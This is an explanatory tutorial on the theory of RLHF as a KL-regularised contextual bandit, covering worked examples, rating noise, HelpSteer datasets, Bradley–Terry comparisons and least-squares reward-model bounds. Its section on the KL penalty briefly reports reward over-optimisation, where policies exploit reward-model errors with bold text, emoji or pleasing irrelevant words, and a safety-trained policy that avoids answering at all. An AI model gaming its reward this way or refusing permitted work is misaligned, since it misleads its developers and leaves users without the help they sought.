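# Online reinforcement learning from human feedback as a KL-regularised contextual bandit

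## Prompts as contexts, responses as actions, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can specify one, such as summarising an article or replying helpfully to a question. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all used it to train their chatbots.

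Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the usual procedure for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They started from GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict text from the internet, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores an answer to a prompt, with higher scores for answers that people would prefer. Finally, they used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its answers scored well with the reward model. Contractors preferred the answers of a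 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

A developer can repeat the last two steps by collecting new judgements on the latest model's answers, retraining the reward model, and retraining the language model against it. Ouyang and colleagues did this only a little, and most of their rankings were of answers from the supervised models. But according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic and Meta repeated the cycle roughly once a week, collecting new preferences from crowdworkers on each new model's answers.

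This cycle is simplest to analyse when the feedback is absolute ratings. An absolute rating scores one answer on its own, such as from 1 to 5 or as correct or incorrect, whereas a comparison only shows which of two answers somebody prefers.

### The contextual bandit

Theorists model the cycle as a contextual bandit. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it. In the contextual version, the gambler also gets some information before each play. *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Multi-armed Bandits with Side Information* (Langford and Zhang, 2007) defines the problem formally. On each round, a random draw sets the context and a reward between 0 and 1 for each machine, or arm. The player sees the context, picks one arm, and sees only that arm's reward.

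Their motivating case was web advertising. The page is the context, the ads are the arms, and a click brings in revenue. The site's owner never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on a different ad. So the owner has to show some ads that look worse to learn about them (exploration), and each time probably loses revenue that showing the best-looking ad (exploitation) would have earned.

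A language model fits the same mould:

| Contextual bandit | Web advertising | Language model | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The page | The prompt | x |
| Action, or arm | The ad | The whole response | a |
| Reward | Revenue from a click | The rating | r, with expected value R*(x, a) |
| Policy | The rule for choosing ads | The model, as a probability distribution over responses | π |

In each round, the model receives a prompt drawn from a fixed distribution and samples one response, which a person or an automatic checker rates. The ratings that other responses would have received remain unknown. Ouyang and colleagues describe their training set-up as a "bandit environment", in which each episode consists of one customer prompt, one response and one reward.

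### Why a whole response can count as one action

A language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. PPO treats each token as a separate action, but *Back to Basics* (2024) argues for treating the whole response as a single action. The reward model scores only the finished response, so the tokens before the end earn no reward of their own. The next state is also fully predictable, because it is always the text so far plus the token just written, whereas in a video game or a robotics task the world responds after every move and planning has to allow for that. The problem therefore reduces to two states, the prompt and the finished response, with one choice between them.

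This simplification gives a whole response one score, which doesn't show which part earned it, so a long proof with a single wrong line gets the same low score throughout. Both views are in use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes token-level methods, which train an extra network to estimate how much each token contributed, and response-level methods, which compute one figure and apply it to every token.

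There are also too many arms to try each one even once. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 200-token responses has about 940 digits. Learning therefore depends on a reward model that generalises from the responses people have rated to those they haven't.

The argument fails for conversations of several turns, because the user's next message depends on what the model just wrote and can't be predicted exactly. The bandit model assumes that each prompt arrives independently of earlier responses, which is reasonable for isolated questions but poor for a long dialogue or an agent working with tools. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extends its analysis to a process of H steps, each with its own reward and penalty. The guarantee still holds, but with an extra factor of H².

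### Why anyone wants a penalty

In this example, one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy π_0 is the starting model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under π_0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| True reward R* | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The starting model gives the best response least often. Its average reward is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.51.

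If people rate ten responses from this model, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten is C, and the fitted reward R̂ for C is then a guess. A policy that only maximises R̂ puts all its probability on the response with the highest estimate, so if the guess is too high, the policy could always produce C. The problem is worse in a real language model, which has so many possible responses that some unrated ones will almost certainly have estimates that are far too high, and maximising R̂ favours those responses.

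Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, mention policies that produce too much bold text or too many emoji because the learned reward favours them. Xiong and colleagues mention models that repeat pleasing but irrelevant words. They also describe how the failure develops when the reward model was trained only on responses from π_0. Early in training, the policy still writes similar responses, and the learned and true rewards rise together. As the policy moves away from π_0, it produces responses unlike any in the training data, and the learned reward stops tracking the true one. This is usually called reward over-optimisation.

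A second reason for the penalty would hold even with a perfect reward model. A policy that only maximises reward gives one fixed response to each prompt, but people generally want a generative model to vary its responses. Narrow rewards make this worse. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, the policy that maximises a "safety reward" tends to avoid answering at all. Heavy training can also weaken abilities the model acquired earlier, a loss that practitioners call the alignment tax.

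So developers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from π_0. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of responses the reward model had data on, but it does not correct the reward model.

### The penalised objective

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single prompt,

KL(π‖π_0) = Σ π(a|x) · log [π(a|x) / π_0(a|x)],

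where the sum runs over all responses a and the logarithm is natural. In words: for each response, take the log of how much more likely the new policy makes it, then average these logs using the new policy's probabilities. With many prompts, average over the prompts as well. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

The policy (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) moves some probability from A to C. Response A contributes 0.4 × log(0.4/0.6) = −0.162 to the divergence, B contributes nothing, and C contributes 0.3 × log 3 = 0.330, for a total of about 0.167. A policy that always answers C has a divergence of log 10, or 2.303.

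Papers often call this the "reverse" KL divergence, because the average is over the new policy's responses rather than π_0's. If a policy gives any probability to a response that π_0 never produces, the divergence is infinite. For this reason, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, assume that π_0 gives every response some positive probability. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio for the whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. A penalty on every token, which Ouyang and colleagues used, therefore adds up to the penalty on the response.

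The regularised objective is expected true reward minus the weighted penalty:

J(π) = E[R*(x, a)] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_0).

With η = 4 the example gives:

| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL from π_0 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.61 | 0.167 | 0.568 |
| Always C (0, 0, 1) | 0.90 | 2.303 | 0.324 |

Always giving the response with the highest reward yields a lower J than keeping π_0 unchanged. The highest possible J is about 0.574. The policy that reaches it, π*, still gives all three responses, and a simple formula computes it from π_0 and the rewards. In this theory, the "best" policy is always the one with the highest J, even if R* is known exactly.

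**A larger η means a weaker penalty**, because η is in the denominator. The policy that always answers C scores 0.842 at η = 40, far above the starting model, but −1.403 at η = 1. Notation differs between papers, which causes confusion. Practitioners usually write β for the multiplier 1/η, as Ouyang and colleagues do, so η = 4 corresponds to β = 0.25. Xiong and colleagues use η for the multiplier itself, so a large η in their paper means a strong penalty.

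### Measuring how well learning goes

The suboptimality gap of a policy π is J(π*) − J(π). In the example, it is 0.064 for the starting model, 0.006 for the policy (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and 0.250 for always answering C. Nobody can compute the gap in practice because it depends on R*, which is unknown, so the theory gives upper bounds on it.

Regret is the sum of the gaps of the policies used over T rounds. A learner that uses the starting model for one round and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for another has a regret of 0.070. Sample complexity is the number of rated responses a method needs before its final policy has a gap of at most ε, however bad its earlier policies were. Regret is the natural measure for a system that learns while serving real users, because they read the responses it tries out. Sample complexity suits a developer who pays raters before releasing a model.

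A bound on regret also gives a bound on sample complexity. If regret grows like √T, the average gap per round shrinks like 1/√T, so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² ratings. If regret grows only like log T, about 1/ε ratings are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01, these rates give 10,000 and 100 ratings, each multiplied by constants that can be large.

The source of the rated responses also matters. In online learning, people rate responses from updated policies as training goes on. In offline learning, the developer has a fixed dataset and can't collect more feedback. Hybrid learning starts with a fixed dataset and then adds new feedback. Xiong and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 2, whose developers started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training mixture throughout.

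### Where the formulation comes from

Langford and Zhang's bandit had numerical rewards and no reference policy. A second line of work replaced the numerical rewards with comparisons. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009), Yue, Broder and colleagues considered cases such as the taste of food or the quality of search results, where people struggle to give a score but can easily say which of two options they prefer. Their learner picks two options per round and sees only which one won a noisy comparison. They measured regret by how likely the best option would be to beat the ones chosen. Nothing in their set-up discourages the learner from settling permanently on one option, and it should do so once it has found the best one.

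Early theory of RLHF grew out of dueling bandits and kept their objective, which has no KL penalty, although people training language models were already using one. Xiong and colleagues added the penalty to the learning objective, which makes the optimal policy stochastic. Their proofs still followed standard bandit arguments and gave a sample complexity of order 1/ε², the same as without the penalty.

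So the penalty changed the goal, but apparently not how hard it was to reach. In November 2024 Zhao and colleagues proved that, for small ε, learning with the penalty takes fewer ratings than learning without it. Their paper, published at NeurIPS in 2025, acknowledges that Tiapkin and co-authors had already obtained similarly fast rates for multi-step problems in which the learner only explores and bad rounds don't count against it. For bandits without contexts, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) traces how this advantage disappears as the penalty weakens and regret goes back to growing as √T.

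### The loop

The 2024 algorithm of Zhao and colleagues reduces the training cycle to five steps:

1. **Rate.** Draw prompts, sample a response to each from π_0, and collect an absolute rating for every response. In the example about six in ten of these ratings go to A and one in ten to C.
2. **Fit.** Find the reward function R̂ that best matches the ratings, by least squares.
3. **Plan.** Compute the policy that maximises the regularised objective with R̂ in place of R*. The analysis assumes a procedure that does this exactly, known as a planning oracle.
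4. **Sample again.** Draw new prompts, sample responses from the new policy, and collect ratings for those. If R̂ is roughly right, C now turns up much more often.
5. **Refit.** Fit the reward again on the old and new ratings together, and plan once more to get the final policy.

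## Collecting absolute ratings and treating them as noisy rewards

The first step of the loop produces a list of prompts, responses and ratings. To learn from the list, the theory needs an assumption about how a rating relates to the true reward. In their 2025 paper on logarithmic regret, Zhao and colleagues assume

r = R*(x, a) + ε,

where r is the rating, R* the true reward and ε noise, an independent random error with a mean of zero. In the running example, R* is 0.4 for response A. If one rater gives A a reward of 0.75, the noise in that rating is +0.35. If another gives it 0.25, the noise is −0.15.

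R* is the expected rating, so the noise has zero mean by definition. Treating ratings as noisy rewards does assume that R* stays the same throughout data collection and that one rating's error doesn't predict the next one's.

Very large errors also have to be rare. In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues assume that every rating lies between 0 and a known maximum B. The 2025 paper assumes instead that the noise is 1-sub-Gaussian. Noise is σ-sub-Gaussian if

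E[exp(λε)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ.

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, so the condition roughly means that large errors are no more common than under that distribution. Zero-mean errors within an interval of length L satisfy it with σ = L/2, so the errors in ratings between 0 and 1 satisfy it with σ = 1/2.

Under this condition, the average of n independent ratings between 0 and 1 differs from R* by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). For t = 0.15, this bound is about 2% with 100 ratings, but with four ratings it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

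### Forty ratings of three responses

Suppose raters score responses from 1 to 5, and the developer converts each score s into the reward (s − 1)/4. A score of 1 becomes 0, a 3 becomes 0.5 and a 5 becomes 1. The developer samples 40 responses from π_0 and gets 24 of A, 12 of B and 4 of C, which happens to match π_0's probabilities exactly.

| Response | Number of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s, 5s | Ratings | Mean score | Mean reward | True reward R* |
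|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 8, 8, 4, 0 | 24 | 2.5 | 0.375 | 0.4 |
| B | 0, 2, 4, 4, 2 | 12 | 3.5 | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

The averages rank the three responses correctly, but C's average is 0.15 too low. The typical error of an average is the standard deviation of one rating divided by √n. Scores for A and B have a standard deviation of about one point, or 0.25 in reward, so the typical error is 0.05 for A and 0.07 for B. If C's scores vary as much, its typical error is 0.125, so the developer's estimate is least precise for C, the best response.

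### Ratings from people: HelpSteer

Zhao and colleagues give NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as an example of absolute ratings. *HelpSteer* (2023) has 37,000 samples, in which one annotator scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators in the United States scored two responses to each of 10,681 prompts on the same five attributes, from 0 to 4. At least three people scored each response.

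The team measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. This version weights a four-point disagreement sixteen times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
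| After better guidelines and checks | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of this improvement came from clearer instructions and some from discarding data. When annotators disagreed strongly, the team recruited two more and kept the three scores that agreed most closely. It also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, then dropped the roughly 10% of samples where helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. In total, it discarded about half of all annotations.

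This filtering reduces noise, but it can also change R*. If five people score a response 0, 3, 4, 4 and 4, the average is 3, but the three scores in closest agreement average 4. The person who gave a 0 may have been careless, or may have been the only one to notice a serious mistake.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Some raters are harsher than others. Suppose half of them score one point too high and half one point too low. If each response goes to a random rater, these errors cancel out on average. But in the example they double the variance of a rating, so the developer needs twice as many ratings for the same precision.

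Random assignment of raters is essential here. If a single harsh rater scores all four copies of C, C's average reward drops by 0.25, and more ratings from the same person won't fix it. If harsh raters score every response to certain prompts, they lower the scores of all responses to those prompts equally, so the same response still looks best.

Different groups of raters seem to use scales differently. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators how much better one response was than another. Annotators from one contractor, Scale AI, mostly chose "better", while those from another, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". This may be because the contractors trained people differently, or because Translated's annotators worked on the multilingual prompts, which may have been easier and produced more evenly matched responses.

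Raters' standards can also drift. This is particularly harmful in online learning because later policies produce different responses. If the first round is mostly A, the second is mostly C, and raters become half a point stricter in between, C loses up to 0.125 relative to A. Re-rating some old responses in each round would reveal the change.

A taste that all raters share changes R* itself. Suppose every rater adds half a point to long or heavily formatted answers, and A is such an answer. Its expected score rises from 2.6 to 3.1, so with more ratings its average reward approaches 0.525 instead of 0.4. Under the theory, 0.525 is then the true reward.

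It's hard to tell from the data how common this is. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between a response's length and its helpfulness score was only 0.08, compared with 0.20 in the first dataset. That suggests little bias towards length, but we can't tell from a correlation whether raters favour long answers for their length or because they are better.

The top of the scale causes a similar problem. When two responses both get the top rating, their ratings don't show which is better. HelpSteer2's coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, so they did little to separate responses from strong models. In a training loop, the problem gets worse with each round as the policy improves and more responses reach the maximum.

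Finally, averaging scores assumes that the steps between them are equal. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that an ordinary 1-to-5 scale doesn't justify this assumption. A policy that scores 1 half the time and 5 half the time has the same average as one that always scores 3, but it is much worse if a 1 means dangerous medical advice and a 3 means a dull answer. Collecting more ratings doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the average more precise.

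### Ratings from checkers and AI judges

In mathematics and programming, a program can often do the rating. It compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Zhao and colleagues cite the use of these ratings to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 as a reason to study absolute ratings rather than comparisons.

A checker of this kind normally gives the same response the same score every time, so any error is bias rather than noise. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes checkers that reject correct answers because of how they are written, such as "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". R* is then 0 for a correct response. Reward models trained on human judgements tend to make the opposite error, giving high scores to answers merely because they are long or agree with the user.

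A language model can also act as the judge, which is cheaper than hiring people and works for questions without a single correct answer. But its mistakes are also partly systematic. Wang and colleagues note in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper that GPT-4, a model from 2023, favours its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. GPT-4 picked the better response in 86% of cases on RewardBench, a test of almost 3,000 response pairs, well below the best reward models trained on careful human annotations. Later judges are much stronger, but asking a judge the same question repeatedly still wouldn't average out a consistent bias.

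Another weakness of judges that compare two responses is that the order can affect their choice. In the RLBFF experiments, the judge RewardAnything-8B chose correctly 77% of the time when the better response came first and 65% when it came second. Judges that score one response at a time avoid this problem.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Most RLHF data consists of comparisons, and theorists usually connect these to rewards with the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x, it sets the probability that a person prefers response a₁ to response a₂ at

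P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R*(x, a₁) − R*(x, a₂)])).

If the two rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. With the example's rewards, C beats A in 62% of comparisons, C beats B in 57% and B beats A in 55%.

The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards. Adding 10 to the rewards of A, B and C leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, which can differ for each prompt. Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer2 paper that a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be no better than a response that scores 2 on another.

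This ambiguity doesn't affect the best policy in the bandit model, because adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes J by the same amount for every policy. But it matters to a developer who wants to discard every response below a fixed standard, or to check whether a model does badly on a certain type of prompt.

Comparisons also contain little information about large reward gaps. The worse response wins about 7 times in 1,000 if the gap is 5, and about 2.5 times in 1,000 if the gap is 6. Telling these cases apart takes many comparisons because the worse response wins so rarely. The number of comparisons needed to estimate a gap with a given precision grows as 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the better response wins. For a large gap B, this is roughly e^B.

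The factor in the theory comes from this. In the 2024 bounds of Zhao and colleagues, the number of ratings needed grows with B², while the number of comparisons needed grows with e^B.

| Largest reward gap B | How often the better response wins | B² (ratings) | e^B (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 25 | 148 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 100 | 22,026 |

A developer can rescale ratings to lie between 0 and 1, but can't shrink B by rescaling comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry model ties the gap between two responses' rewards to how often people choose each one. If people prefer one response to another 99% of the time, the gap is log 99, or about 4.6, so e^B is at least 99. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes Bradley–Terry rewards between 0 and 1, which implies that people prefer the worst possible response to the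 best one 27% of the time.

These upper bounds show how many comparisons are enough, not how many are necessary. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound for comparisons that has no e^B factor.

### Whether to collect ratings or comparisons

Wu and colleagues say RLHF relies on comparisons because people find comparing easier than scoring, which is also the argument that motivated dueling bandits. When comparing, raters also don't have to agree on what a 3 means, and they can express differences too small to show on a five-point scale.

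In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA collected both kinds of feedback on the same responses. Annotators scored the two HelpSteer2 responses to each prompt, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Agreement on the comparisons was 0.489 before filtering, hardly more than the 0.465 for helpfulness scores at the start of HelpSteer2. The scales differ, so this is a rough check, but it doesn't suggest that people agree much more easily when comparing than when scoring.

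The comparisons did contain extra information. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

The team then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training data | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, using only which response won | 91.5% |
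| Comparisons, counting stronger preferences more | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7% |

Ratings and comparisons worked about equally well, as long as the training used the strength of each preference. Combining them worked best. When the team turned the ratings into comparisons and used those for the second stage instead, accuracy was 92.9%, so the improvement came from the new judgements rather than the change in training method.

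The differences are small, and the team chose which version of each model to report partly by its RewardBench score, so a gap of 0.3 points means little. The ratings also weren't completely absolute, because annotators scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which the team had found made their scores more consistent. In the bandit model, a rater sees one response to each prompt and has nothing to compare it with.

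A rating needs only one response, whereas a comparison needs two. Ratings also record how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons without this information can't always identify the best model. Suppose one model answers a medical question better and another answers a style question better. Two developers agree on which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that uses only these comparisons will choose the same model for both developers, and one of them will get the wrong model.

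The Bradley–Terry model infers how much better one response is than another from how often people choose each. But Whitfill and Slocum argue that this measures how obvious the difference is rather than how much it matters. For example, people will almost always reject an answer that contains either an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, even though the dangerous advice is much worse.

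In the bandit model, a policy can improve on each prompt separately, without doing worse on others. The size of differences in reward still matters, because the objective balances reward against the KL penalty.

Whitfill and Slocum's solution was to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Amounts of money have equal steps, and dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation adjusts for people who name larger sums. They collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs, and annotators said this took 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. In a small test where people also chose between two whole models, training on the amounts picked the model they preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on comparisons alone. The payments were hypothetical. Because people still saw two responses side by side, the result supports measuring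 the size of preferences rather than rating responses separately.

Later work also supports using more than the winner. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces improvised adjustments to the Bradley–Terry method with a statistical model of how people choose between labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) trained image generators with scores from automatic reward models. Using the sizes of the score differences gave better results on all five measures than using only the top image, although those scores don't have the inconsistencies of human ratings.

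NVIDIA has since used both formats. HelpSteer3-Preference contains only comparisons, from more than 6,400 annotators, with an agreement of 0.890 after filtering. RLBFF later returned to judging single responses, but with yes-or-no answers, because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4. It used a language model to turn annotators' written comments into specific judgements, such as whether the code is readable, and trained a reward model to predict them.

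On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, this model scored 83.6%, while a Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons of similar data scored 78.5%. A version that learned only whether each response was helpful scored 79.9%. So most of the improvement came from asking about specific qualities, and less from replacing comparisons with ratings.

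## Fitting the reward model by least squares

The developer now has a list of rated responses and needs a function that predicts ratings, including for responses nobody has rated. Least squares starts with a class of candidate reward functions and picks the one with the smallest total squared error on the ratings:

R̂ = argmin Σ (R(x_i, a_i) − r_i)²,

where the sum runs over all n ratings and the minimum is over every function R in the class.

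Squaring the errors makes the fit aim at the average rating. If a response has true reward R* and the model predicts c, the expected squared error is

E[(c − r)²] = (c − R*)² + Var(r).

The variance of the ratings doesn't depend on the prediction c, so the expected squared error is smallest when c = R*. Minimising absolute error would give the median instead. If a response has ratings of 0, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, least squares gives 0.75, while absolute error gives 1 however low the lowest rating is. The theory defines the true reward as the expected rating, so the reward model should be fitted to the mean.

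### A table of responses

The simplest class is a table with a separate number for each response. The total squared error then splits into one sum per response, and the number that minimises each sum is the average of that response's ratings. In the example, R̂ is therefore 0.375 for A, 0.625 for B and 0.75 for C, with the largest error on C.

The total squared error on the ratings is 2.1875 for the fitted table R̂ and 2.3 for the true reward R*. R̂ has the lower error because it also fits some of the noise.

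A table of average ratings doesn't work for a real language model, which rarely generates the same long response twice. Almost every average would come from a single rating, so the table would fit the data almost perfectly but couldn't predict ratings for new responses.

### A linear model

A linear model describes each response by a list of d numbers, its features φ(x, a), and predicts the reward θ·φ(x, a). Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives a closed formula for the weights:

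θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ_i r_i, where Λ = Σ φ_i φ_iᵀ.

Λ, the covariance matrix of the features (without subtracting their means), measures how much data there is in each direction of feature space. If every rating has noise with standard deviation σ, the typical error of the prediction for a response with features φ is σ√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). In a table, each response has its own feature, so Λ has the counts 24, 12 and 4 on its diagonal, and the formula gives σ/√24, σ/√12 and σ/√4.

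Suppose instead that the features are a constant and the number of worked examples in the response, which is 0 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C. The true rewards then lie exactly on a line, 0.4 + 0.1 × (number of examples). With σ = 0.25, the two fits compare as follows:

| Response | True reward | Table | Linear fit | Typical error, table | Typical error, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.393 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
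| B | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.565 | 0.072 | 0.046 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.822 | 0.125 | 0.105 |

The linear fit halves the error on C because the ratings of A and B also help determine the line. The error on B happens to be slightly larger this time, although B's typical error is smaller.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) use √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) to measure how well the data cover a direction. They add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Λ so that its inverse exists even if the rated responses don't cover every direction.

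### A neural network

Most reward models are language models with a different last layer. The network takes the prompt and the response as input, and a linear layer turns its final internal representation into a score. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on HelpSteer2 to predict all five attribute scores.

This resembles the linear model, except that training usually changes the features as well as the weights. No closed formula gives the function with the smallest error, and gradient descent may not find it. The theory assumes that it does, but the proof below only requires that R̂ have no more error on the ratings than R* has. A large network can achieve that by memorising the ratings, but it may still predict poorly elsewhere. Developers therefore often stop training early and choose the version that does best on held-out data, even though it fits the training data less closely.

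*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) compares the two common ways of training reward models, using 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Each model was trained by least squares on HelpSteer2's ratings, and separately with the Bradley–Terry method on comparisons of the same responses. Least squares scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the 40 models. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, it scored 83.2%, compared with 68.7% for Bradley–Terry. The paper also reports more overfitting and instability with Bradley–Terry.

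This doesn't show that ratings are always better. The two methods perform about equally with 70-billion-parameter models, so least squares may just work better with weaker ones. The team also used held-out comparisons to choose how to combine the five attribute scores. And RewardBench only tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher, whereas the bandit theory also requires the size of the difference in scores to be right.

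The starting model made a large difference too. With least squares, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9%. The Tulu 3 project's supervised fine-tuned version scored 84.2%, but the same model after two further stages of training scored only 80.2%.

### How large the error can be

The error bound rests on two ideas.

**Realisability** is the assumption that R* belongs to the class. It always holds for a table. It holds for the line above only because the true rewards lie on a line. Nobody can check it for a neural network. The section "Judging the result" covers what happens when it fails.

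The **covering number** N(α) measures the size of a class. It is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within α of one of them, for every prompt and response. For a table of three rewards between 0 and 1 and α = 0.05, each reward needs ten values (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95), so N is 10³ = 1,000. For lines whose predictions for A and C lie between 0 and 1, N is 100, because those two predictions determine the line. The bounds depend on log N, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of free parameters.

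The proof in the 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues starts by comparing the losses of R̂ and R*. Let D_i be the error R̂ − R* on the i-th rated response, ε_i the noise in its rating, and S = ΣD_i² the total squared error of the fitted rewards. The difference between prediction and rating is D_i − ε_i for R̂ and −ε_i for R*. R̂ has the smallest loss in the class and R* is in the class, so

Σ(D_i − ε_i)² ≤ Σε_i².

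Expanding the square gives S ≤ 2ΣD_iε_i. In the example, S is 0.1125 and the right-hand side is 0.225.

The next step is to show that this cross term, ΣD_iε_i, is small. For a function chosen before anyone sees the ratings, the noise is as likely to push the sum up as down, so most of it cancels. If ratings lie between 0 and B, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound on sums of zero-mean errors, gives

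ΣD_iε_i ≤ √(2B² S log(1/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ.

But R̂ depends on the ratings, and least squares tends to select functions whose errors correlate with the noise. So the inequality has to hold for every function in the class at once. If the class has N functions, it is enough to allow each one a failure probability of δ/N, which replaces log(1/δ) with log(N/δ). If the class is infinite, the proof applies this argument to a finite cover and adds a term for the distance between R̂ and the nearest function in the cover.

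Apart from that extra term, this leaves S ≤ 2√(2B² S log(N/δ)). Dividing by √S and squaring gives

S ≤ 8B² log(N/δ).

The paper's version has a constant of 16, log(2N/δ) instead of log(N/δ), and an extra term proportional to αnB. If α is proportional to 1/n, that term stays constant and log N grows only slowly with n.

So the total squared error hardly grows with the number of ratings, and the average squared error falls roughly like 1/n. As the table shows, a response with k ratings has an expected squared error of σ²/k and appears k times in the sum, so it contributes σ² however large k is. With three responses and σ = 0.25, the expected total is 0.1875 whether there are 40 ratings or 40,000.

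The constants in the bound are pessimistic. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues gives a sharper version, S ≤ 8σ² log(NT/δ), which holds for a finite class with σ-sub-Gaussian noise and for all T rounds at once. For 1,000 functions, ratings between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, it guarantees an average squared error below 0.01 after about 3,600 ratings. For the three-response table, the expected error reaches that level after about 19. The bound is useful for showing how the error changes with n and the size of the class, but much less useful for deciding how many ratings to buy.

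### From rated responses to new ones

So far, the bound covers only the responses in the dataset. A function, such as a network that memorises its data, could be accurate on those responses and wrong on all others.

A second lemma in the 2024 paper rules this out for new responses from the same policy. It compares the average squared difference between two functions on the data with the expected difference under the policy π that produced the data. These squared differences lie between 0 and B², so when their mean is small, their variance is small too. Because of this, the gap between the two averages shrinks like 1/n rather than the usual 1/√n. The proof takes a union over all pairs of functions in the cover, and combining it with the first bound gives

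E_π[(R̂ − R*)²] ≤ (43B²/n) log(2N/δ) + a term proportional to α.

This is an average under the policy that produced the data. In the example, the expected squared error is 0.0028 for responses from π_0, but eight times as much, 0.0225, for a policy that always answers C. The reward model is the same in both cases, but it is least accurate on C.

In general, if the average squared error for a prompt is v, the error on a response with probability p can be as large as √(v/p). With v = 0.0028, the limit is 0.17 for C. For a response that π_0 gives one time in a million, the limit is 53, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A good model may still predict the reward of such a response well because the response resembles others in the data. Coverage coefficients measure how much this helps (see "Sampling in two stages, and how many ratings that takes").

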